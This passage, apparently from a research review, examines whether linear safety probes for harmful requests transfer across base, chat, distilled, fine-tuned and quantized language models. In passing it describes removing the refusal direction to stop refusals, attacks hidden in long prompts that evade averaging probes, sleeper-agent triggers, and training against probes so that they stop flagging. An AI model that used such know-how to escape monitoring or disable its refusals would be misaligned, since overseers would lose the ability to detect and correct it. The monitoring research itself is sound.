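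In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 were active on any token. They measured the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction missed. Switching from web text to chat text raised this share by about 5% with the same model, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. A probe trained on web documents and run on conversations may have a similar problem even if the model hasn't been updated.

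They also doubted that dictionaries transfer only because the activations barely change. On identical text, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens. On these tokens, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activation with 0.3 to 0.7 times the error of using the base activation in its place. The researchers had selected tokens where the two activations differed, which makes this a weak baseline, but the result still shows that the base dictionary can express much of the change.

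The features active on these tokens often differed between the models. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features persist while the text that activates them changes. In the equation h' = A h + c + r, this would put much of the change in the residual r, so no single rotation or shift could undo that part.

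They used refusal to test whether drift affects behaviour, building on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it from the model's activations stops the model refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 base-dictionary features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features were in both sets. The researchers then combined the features in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation from the set selected with chat activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true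 direction did. Removing the one from the set selected with base activations cut the share only to about 70%.

The result supports the idea that fine-tuning gave existing features a new role. It doesn't rule out new representations, because the better approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction and captured about a quarter of its squared length. The researchers also used different prompts for the two models, reading the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a line break in a plainer format, which may account for some of the difference between the two sets.

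This kind of drift is a problem for a frozen probe because the probe's weights are based only on how features behaved on the old model's labelled prompts. If a feature starts to signal harmfulness after fine-tuning, the probe may have given it a weight near zero, or a weight that reflects something else.

### Which features are new in a chat model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single activation strength, computed from both models' activations, but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, the feature contributes nothing there. Researchers had taken this as a sign that chat-tuning created the concept the feature represents.

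Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that crosscoder features that seem new in the chat-tuned model often are not. The original training method penalizes each feature by its activation times the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model. When the base model uses a feature only weakly, this penalty can shrink the feature's base direction to zero, which makes a shared concept look new.

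The penalty also doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting one shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent the same concept with a direction of length 1. If the crosscoder uses one shared feature, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it uses one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, and the two always activate together, the penalty is still 2, but the concept appears to be unique to each model.

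To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, and most failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder with no length penalty and a fixed budget of active features. Representing one concept with two features uses up two places in that budget, which discourages double counting. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed.

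Many of these features had clear meanings. One activated when the user stated something false, another on questions about the model's own experiences or emotions, and others on requests for harmful instructions or on stereotyping remarks. To test whether such features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The half that the crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine response tokens they measured, compared with 6% for the other half.

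Around 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template markers. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well as using the most chat-specific half of the features. A probe on a template marker therefore reads activations that chat-tuning changed a lot.

The crosscoder evidence may be compatible with feature drift, despite seeming to conflict with it, because Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. Suppose both models have a direction for false statements, but only the chat model activates it when a user makes a mistake in conversation. A crosscoder could then list the direction as chat-only. Under either account, a frozen probe that relies on the concept should have trouble.

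### Whether refusal comes from fine-tuning

Base models can refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and they warn that small changes to the prompt can change a base model's refusal rate considerably.

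In Qwen and Gemma, refusal seemed to work the same way before and after chat-tuning. Adding the refusal direction to the base models made them refuse more, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. A direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model. In LLaMA 1 7B, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, although removing Vicuna's own direction worked in Vicuna, the chat version.

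Training data might explain the difference. LLaMA's web text predates ChatGPT, whereas the other two models' pretraining data could have included ChatGPT's refusals. A comment on the post adds that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the later Qwen2's included synthetic text and instruction data. So base models may refuse partly because their training resembled chat-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA still refused about half of the harmful requests.

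Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found larger changes when they varied the training method. Starting from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, they trained each model to refuse in three ways:

- supervised tuning on example replies
- supervised tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe
- ORPO, a form of preference tuning

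They estimated the refusal direction in every version from 256 pairs of prompts. In all three families, each tuning method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Tuning with reasoning produced the most distinct direction. Even for the two most similar methods, plain supervised tuning and ORPO, the cosine similarity between their directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's late layers.

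The refusal direction can also serve as a crude linear probe for harmful requests. Those two Gemma versions' refusal directions have a cosine of 0.72, an angle of about 44°. If the activation clouds are round, as assumed earlier, a probe moved between the two versions would score an AUROC of about 0.82 where a refit probe scored 0.90. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the angle, since Varshney found that it barely lowers the cosine with this many prompts, at least on a smaller model.

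The components that most affect refusal also varied. Nguyen and colleagues replaced one component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one and measured how this affected the model's choice between refusing and complying. In Llama, the largest effect after plain supervised tuning came from a single attention head, which suppressed refusal. After tuning with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block that promoted refusal, and after ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward blocks. In Qwen3, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects under every method.

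Some of this variation may not come from the training method. ORPO needs paired replies, so its runs used a different set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for the other two methods. For Gemma, the ranking of components was also unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts, with rank correlations of 0.45 for supervised tuning and 0.39 for ORPO.

The two studies are compatible to some extent because they tested different things. Kissane and colleagues asked whether a direction still controls refusal, while Nguyen and colleagues measured how far it had turned. If the chat model's direction were 45° from the base model's, adding it would still push activations along the base direction with 71% of its strength, but removing it would take away only half of the base direction's component. Removal is therefore the stricter test. It worked in Gemma, which suggests either that the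 released chat model's direction stayed less than 45° from the base model's or that halving the component is enough to stop a base model refusing.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares OLMo checkpoints released after successive training stages. The base model rarely refused, and its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. After supervised tuning, the model refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction, which stayed closely aligned with the final model's through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The stages differed in data as well as method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the change.

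If other families behave like OLMo, a probe meant to predict refusal would transfer better from the supervised checkpoint than from the base model. But Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A probe for harmful requests could therefore still work after a change in how the model refuses, provided it learned to detect harm in the request rather than the model's upcoming refusal.

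## Base-model probes on chat-tuned and distilled successors

Early evidence that a probe can transfer between related models came from Anthropic in 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to act harmfully. They subtracted a model's mean activation on one prompt from its mean activation on a contrasting one, and used the difference as a direction for detecting the trigger. According to Tsatsos, these directions transferred between agents with different hidden goals only when the agents shared a base model. These agents were fine-tuned from the same base, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained on the base itself would work on its chat-tuned or distilled successors.

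### Harmful requests in four model families

Tsatsos used XSTest to train a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models. Each probe was then run unchanged on the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from the base and on the chat model that the base's own developer released. Tsatsos also refit a probe on every successor with the same prompts.

Tsatsos sorted the 450 prompts into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words together. Probes were trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, with each group serving once as the test group, so a probe couldn't score well by remembering near-identical prompts from training. Tsatsos also used the training groups to choose the probe's layer.

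For an independent test, Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and scored them on 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. The table gives each probe's AUROC. The OR-Bench values for frozen probes come from adding the published change to the base model's score.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | XSTest: base | XSTest: frozen | XSTest: refit | OR-Bench: base | OR-Bench: frozen | OR-Bench: refit |
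|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
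| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.702 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

Moving a probe from the base model to a successor changed its AUROC by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. No probe came close to Duan's limits for a stale probe on XSTest. On OR-Bench, only the Qwen2.5-32B probe had a high enough initial AUROC for those limits to apply, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.015.

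On XSTest, the refit probes outperformed the frozen ones on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. This is because harmful and benign prompts were easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, and the frozen probes captured only part of that improvement. On OR-Bench, the gap reached about 0.06 for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The refit probe isn't an upper bound on OR-Bench, because it was also trained on XSTest, and the frozen probe beat it on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

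XSTest is small, so these averages are uncertain. For the distilled models, the 95% intervals for the change in AUROC extend down to −0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.034 for Llama-3.1-8B. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow, because any two test rounds share six of their seven training groups. The loss on XSTest could therefore be near Duan's limit of 0.05. But OR-Bench has more prompts, and none of its intervals extend below −0.026.

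A probe can also transfer well on average but fail on one topic. When Tsatsos used a single fixed layer per family, the Llama probe lost only 0.019 on the distilled model overall, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Each group had 50 to 75 prompts, so some of this variation is probably noise. Still, an operator who cares most about one category of harm should test the probe on that category.

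### Why the rotation did little damage

The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe one rotated in both kinds of successor. To test whether it had rotated more than other directions, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Each of the 35 ways to split eight prompt groups into two sets of four gave one control direction. The other three came from surface features of the prompt: whether it opened with "How", whether any later word had a capital letter, and whether it was longer than the median.

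Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than any of the 35 splits in three families, and slightly less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These differences were only about 0.01 in cosine, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have rotated the activation space broadly, with no particular effect on harmfulness.

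The frozen probes also kept more of the separation between classes than the angle alone would suggest. For round activation clouds, the cos θ rule predicts that they would keep 82% to 86% of a refit probe's separation on the distilled models, but they kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%. On the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, the refit probe's AUROC is 0.881. Keeping 82% of that separation would give the frozen probe an AUROC of about 0.83, but it scored 0.875.

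A plausible explanation is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the scores. But the evidence is weak. The surplus over cos θ is statistically significant only if one treats the four family averages as independent observations (p = 0.035), and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. It disappears for the chat models, two of which kept more than cos θ and two less.

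Tsatsos concludes that the size of the rotation doesn't predict the change in AUROC, but the published numbers are less clear-cut. Across the eight successors, the angle and the change in AUROC have a correlation of about −0.78 on XSTest, so larger rotations tended to go with slightly worse results. On OR-Bench the correlation is about −0.37. The distilled models also had most of the large angles, so the correlation may reflect some other effect of distillation. Either way the effect is small, since the most rotated model lost 0.011 on XSTest.

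This kind of test can show whether a probe survives changes to a model only if the successor has changed enough. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included models trained from three or more of the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these models from the study because they had barely changed. In a table, their results would look like perfect transfer, so anyone who reports that a probe transfers should also report how much the activations changed.

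### How much the probes rely on wording

A probe that mostly detects alarming words could also transfer well when both models represent those words similarly, even if the successor's representation of harmfulness has changed. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with the text-only classifier mentioned earlier, which scored 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes beat it in every test group of every family, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average.

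On OR-Bench the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' lead over it shrank to between 0.03 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.20 (Qwen2.5-32B). For Llama, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap, so the probe may have picked up little beyond the wording of the prompts. Its result is therefore weak evidence that a representation of harmfulness survived the update. Qwen2.5-32B provides stronger evidence, because its probe clearly beat the text classifier and kept nearly all of its AUROC on both successors.

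The probes also often flagged benign requests that only sounded harmful. At the default threshold, an estimated 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of these requests, compared with 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign requests, although their AUROC had hardly changed.

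Part of that problem comes from changing the prompts, not from updating the model. Tsatsos set another threshold so that each base model's probe caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The same probes on the same models caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. When a study changes the model and the prompts together, researchers can therefore mistake errors caused by the new prompts for effects of the update.

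### Refused knowledge, truth, refusal and privacy

Probes can be used for more than harmful requests, and not all concepts transfer equally well. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied information that a chat model declines to state. They asked base models for numbers such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They wanted to know which number each model would give and don't endorse these figures.

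The base models answered without refusing. For each country, occupation, politician or invented name, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "This document describes", followed by the name, and recorded the last token's activation. They trained a linear probe to predict the base model's answer from this activation. They then ran the probe unchanged on the chat version and compared its predictions with the numbers the chat model gave after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its refusals.

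In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B, a probe trained on the base model predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model itself for many questions. The base-model probe did best on countries and occupations and often did much worse on politicians and invented names. In many of the failures, the chat model's own probe was also poor, which suggests that the activations did not contain a usable answer.

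This test is demanding because the probes were trained on the base model's answers but tested against the chat model's, so a probe could fail because the direction had moved or because the two models gave different answers. It is also lenient because Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success with the Pearson correlation, which, like AUROC, doesn't change if every prediction shifts by a constant. The probes could rank countries correctly and still predict values that are far off.

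In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how base and post-trained models represent two concepts, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For truthfulness, they subtracted the mean activation on false statements ("The city of Seattle is in France") from the mean on true ones. This direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models. Adding it to the activations influenced how the model judged statements, and the base model's direction also had this effect in the post-trained model.

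The refusal direction behaved differently. A direction from the post-trained model worked in the base model, which fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that a direction from a chat model can induce refusals in base models. A direction from the base model had limited effect in the post-trained one. This second transfer is the relevant one for probes, because operators move them from the base model to its successors.

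The asymmetry was reversed for factual knowledge. Du and colleagues took individual activations that carried a fact in one model and copied them into the other. Copying from the base model to the post-trained model almost always changed the answer as intended, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model can't use.

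Tsatsos found that harmful-request probes transfer, although the refusal result might suggest otherwise. The two results could both hold if a base model that seldom refuses has a direction for harmfulness but no strong link from it to refusing. The difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts would then be enough for a probe to detect harm, but not to trigger a refusal in the chat model. Du and colleagues tested whether a direction can control the model, whereas a probe only has to track a property.

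According to Shire and Kim, the probes that Das and Fioretto (2026) trained on Qwen2.5-7B in *NeuroFilter* were less accurate at most layers when Das and Fioretto ran them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes are logistic regressions on the last token of the prompt, trained to detect requests for private information that would be inappropriate in context. For example, an assistant may properly give a customer's policy details to an insurance agent who is handling a claim, but not details the customer shared only with a doctor. Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after any model update.

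The result doesn't directly contradict Tsatsos's. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a uniform shift in the scores can lower it without changing AUROC. Shire and Kim offer some evidence that this particular pair of models is not the cause. With its threshold frozen, their probe for harmful requests had a false-positive rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct within a factor of two of its rate on the base model. The concept being probed may matter more. Das and Fioretto found that the direction marking a privacy violation depends on the context, so their probes may rely on more specific features than a probe for dangerous requests does.

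### Which checkpoint to train on

A base model usually goes through several training stages before release, and a probe can be trained on the model at any of them. Two anonymous papers from October 2026 address which stage to use. Both were still under review when Shire and Kim summarised them.

*Fighting the Drift*, a submission to ICLR 2027, tracks frozen probes through the supervised, preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. At each stage, it compares the frozen probe with a refit one on AUROC and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Most of the gap between the two probes had already appeared after supervised tuning.

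Other work on OLMo models also found the largest changes at the supervised stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on a task that requires the model to recall information from earlier in its prompt. Supervised tuning raised a probe's accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. The model failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 trials before supervised tuning, 58 after it, and 48 at the final checkpoint.

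The same study followed an OLMo-3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall fell, from 0.590 to 0.510 when it had to track ten items, but the performance of refit probes showed no trend. A model's behaviour can therefore change while refit probes perform as well as before. The result doesn't show whether a frozen probe would have performed as well.

*The Base Case*, a submission to ACL Rolling Review, covers more combinations. The researchers trained probes on the base and each post-training checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then ran every probe, without retraining, on the other checkpoints and on fine-tuned versions of the final model. They set each probe's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on the checkpoint where it was trained.

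Rankings held up across these transfers, but the false-positive rate at the fixed threshold drifted. Updating an already post-trained checkpoint caused less drift than updating the base model. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts restored the intended rate only when those prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. The researchers recommend rechecking a probe at its operating point after every update.

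According to the paper's subtitle, safety probes trained on the base model best withstand post-training and fine-tuning. This may be surprising, since a base-trained probe has to transfer across the supervised stage, where the model changes most. One possible reason is that a probe trained on the base model can use only features that exist before post-training, which all of its successors are most likely to share. A probe trained on a chat model can also rely on features that chat-tuning created or repurposed, which further tuning may alter again.

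Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* suspected that some released "base" models had already seen instruction data, and one recommended testing on models with known training data. Such a base model differs less from its chat version, so a probe will appear to transfer better than it would from a model trained on plain text. This concern applies to Tsatsos, because three of the four base models in that study belong to the Qwen2.5 family. OLMo and Apertus largely avoid it because, as *Represented but misread* notes, their training data are known.

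Training on the base model also has a drawback, because probes tend to work better on later checkpoints. Wu and Wei trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For every number of labels they tried, the probe made fewer errors on the supervised, preference-tuned and final checkpoints than on the base model. Probes also improved during pretraining. With a million labels, the error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

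The advantage seems smaller for harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares aligned models with their base versions on matched prompts. The aligned versions scored 0.026 to 0.043 higher, and the base versions still beat the best word-based classifier by at least 0.061.

An operator who monitors a single released chat model and has labels would do best to train the probe on that model. Training on the base model makes more sense for an operator who expects a series of successors and can't label data for each. The performance lost by using an earlier checkpoint may then be worth accepting if the probe stays usable for longer.

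### Chat templates and the choice of tokens

Several of these comparisons depend on the exact input each model receives. A base model normally gets plain text, while a chat model gets the same text inside its template. If each model gets its usual input, the weights, the input text and the position of the final token all change, and any of them could cause a drop in the probe's performance.

The final token is especially sensitive because in a chat template it is often a marker, and Minder and colleagues found that chat-tuning changes activations at those markers a lot. A last-token probe trained on plain text would therefore read an activation that differs in both position and function from those in its training data.

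Averaging over several tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a template ends with five markers and a probe averages the last eight tokens. Only three of those tokens come from the user's request, compared with all eight in plain text. Averaging over only the user's message is closer to a like-for-like comparison. The closing markers can't affect those activations, but the system text and opening markers can because they come before the message.

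Tsatsos gave every model plain text, and all models in a family split each prompt into identical tokens, so any change in the probe's performance must come from the weights. But as Tsatsos acknowledges, plain text is not the chat models' usual format, so the results may not predict how a probe will behave in a chat product. The same caution applies to the DeepSeek models, which are also normally used in a chat format.

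Using the chat template for both models would match the deployed product more closely, but the base model may have seen few or no examples of the template's markers in training, in which case the probe would learn from unusual activations. A third design trains the probe on plain text and runs it on templated prompts, as an operator would when moving an old probe to a new chat model. This measures the combined effect of tuning and format. Running the successor with and without the template shows how much of the drop in probe performance comes from each.

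Shire and Kim tested two sets of model pairs. The first mostly compared base models with chat versions on plain text, while the second covered later post-training stages and new releases and used a different input format. Frozen thresholds failed more often in the first set, but Shire and Kim did not attribute this difference to the kind of update because the input format had also changed.

The tokens can change too. Mistral-7B-Instruct's vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 32,768 entries between versions 0.2 and 0.3, according to Shire and Kim. When a new vocabulary splits a prompt differently, the last eight tokens may cover different text. Counting from the end of the user's message, or matching the text, avoids comparing activations of different words.

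Averaging also causes a problem when prompts get longer. A 50-token harmful passage in a 5,000-token prompt contributes only 1% of the average, so it may barely change the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues tested probes trained on short prompts against attacks hidden in long ones. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, standard linear probes that average over tokens missed 99% of the attacks. Probes that average over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest-scoring window missed 3%, without any training on long prompts.

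Those tests changed only the prompts, but a model update can lead to the same problem. Llama-3-8B accepts at most 8,192 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B accepts 131,072. If users start sending much longer documents after the update, an averaging probe can miss harmful passages even if its direction still works on the new model.

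## Why frozen probes fail more often after fine-tuning than after quantization

In Tsatsos's tests, moving a probe from a base model to a chat or distilled successor changed its AUROC by only a few hundredths. Duan's June 2026 benchmark is less reassuring. Duan trained probes on two chat models, froze the probes, and then updated the models as operators commonly do after release. Quantization rarely harmed the probes, but fine-tuning with a small adapter lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 for nearly half of them.

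### How Duan tested the probes

Duan started from Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already tuned for chat, and trained linear probes for four tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts
- **Personal information:** texts that contain personal details and texts that don't
- **Refusal-compliance:** the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest
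- **High stakes:** synthetic prompts from matched low-stakes and high-stakes templates on the same topics

Despite its name, the refusal-compliance probe predicts whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. Each task had up to 1,000 examples, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The probes used the last token of the prompt after the chat template, at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Duan trained five probes for each combination of model, task and layer, each on a different random subset of the training examples.

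Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. INT8 stores weights in 8 bits and NF4 in 4. GPTQ and AWQ also store weights in fewer bits but choose the stored values more carefully to limit the error. W8A8 uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. The other seven were fine-tunes. Six came from the general, safety and privacy LoRA adapters mentioned earlier, each tested both as a separate adapter and merged into the weights. The seventh was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data.

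Duan calls each combination of model, task, update, layer and probe a cell. Gemma had no public versions for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. Duan calls a fall of at least 0.05 in a stale probe's AUROC a "big drop", and a final AUROC below 0.70 an "operational failure".

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
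| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between fine-tuning and quantization doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. When Duan varied the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The gap appeared in both models and at most layers, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers.

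Separate and merged adapters caused large drops in almost exactly the same cells. How the operator serves the adapter therefore makes little difference, and the drops come from the change in the weights.

The 2,520 cells are not all independent evidence, because the 1,440 LoRA cells come from only six adapters (three per model), each tested at many layers with many probes. Duan's 95% interval for separate LoRA adapters, 40% to 47%, was calculated as if the cells were independent, so it is too narrow. Duan also trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed between them by at most 0.024. One bad training run is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though 0.024 is not small next to a median loss of 0.037.

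QLoRA's higher rate may come from its training data rather than its quantized base. Duan trained the QLoRA adapters only on safety data, whereas the LoRA average also includes general and privacy data. Shire and Kim found that, for the same amount of training, safety data disturbed a frozen threshold more than general data did. Comparing the QLoRA adapter with the LoRA safety adapter alone would better test Duan's suggestion that adapting a quantized model is especially risky.

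Bakker and Louizos (2026) also report, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, that standard probes degraded more after model updates than the probes they designed.

### Which probes failed

Results varied about as much between tasks as between updates. The next table combines all twelve updates, with 630 cells per task. Recall is the true-positive rate, measured here at a 1% false-positive rate.

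| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −0.07 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −0.10 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −0.12 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −0.03 |

A third of these cells are quantization cells, which had only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher. Even if all 16 were in the personal-information task, 344 of its 420 fine-tuning cells (82%) had a big drop. By the same calculation, the rate after fine-tuning was 50% to 54% for harmfulness and 8% to 12% for refusal-compliance.

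Part of the spread comes from the AUROC scale, which compresses differences near 1.0. If an update reduces every probe's class separation by 20%, and scores are normally distributed as in the earlier examples, a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.993 falls by about 0.02, while one that starts at 0.848 falls by about 0.05, which counts as a big drop. Converting the median changes in the table into separation corrects for this. The harmfulness, high-stakes and refusal-compliance probes were about equally robust, keeping roughly 88% to 92% of their separation. The personal-information probes were more fragile, keeping only about 68%.

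AUROC also understated the practical damage. The high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by only 0.014, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The recall drop is a noisy estimate because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% rate amounts to one or two false positives.

### Evidence that the information survived

Duan's refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which indicates drift. But the test covered only 42 of the 768 cells with big drops, and the median gives little information about the worst cases.

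The results also don't seem limited to the last token of the prompt. In 12 cells, Duan also tested probes on the model's response, and their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the probes on the prompt.

Drift can also result from training a model against the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that such training can make a frozen probe stop flagging while a newly fitted one still separates the classes.

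### Predicting which probes will fail

Checking every probe after every update takes work, so Duan tested whether an operator could predict which probes to check first. The predictor used only information available before anyone evaluates the updated model, including the type and purpose of the update, the layer, the probe's original performance, and geometric measures such as the distance between the class centres in the old model's activations.

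Duan scored the predictor by the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the cells by change in AUROC and the real ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Duan compared the predictor with simple averages, such as the mean change for cells with the same update and layer. To test it on new cases, Duan trained it with one category left out and then used it to rank the cells in that category.

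| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Before running the test, Duan required an improvement of at least 0.05. The predictor achieved this in every case except on a new model, where it gained only 0.03. The study included two models, so in that test the predictor had only one to learn from. There is therefore little evidence that it beats a table of averages on a different model.

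Most of the predictive power came from basic facts about the cell. In an ablation, these alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding every other feature raised it to 0.70. The ranking can still save effort. An operator who rechecks only the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than with the simpler methods. Duan recommends the predictor only for deciding what to check first, and advises rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization.

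### Why quantization does less damage

Frozen probes likely fail more often after fine-tuning because it can move activations much further than quantization does. Quantization rounds each weight to a value close to the old one, so the activations also stay close to where they were, while fine-tuning pushes many weights in a coordinated way towards a new behaviour. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs and fine-tuning is not, but Duan didn't test this directly. Preserving the outputs also can't be enough on its own. The rotation experiment by Elhage and colleagues showed that a model can work almost equally well in different coordinates, and the old probe would fail there.

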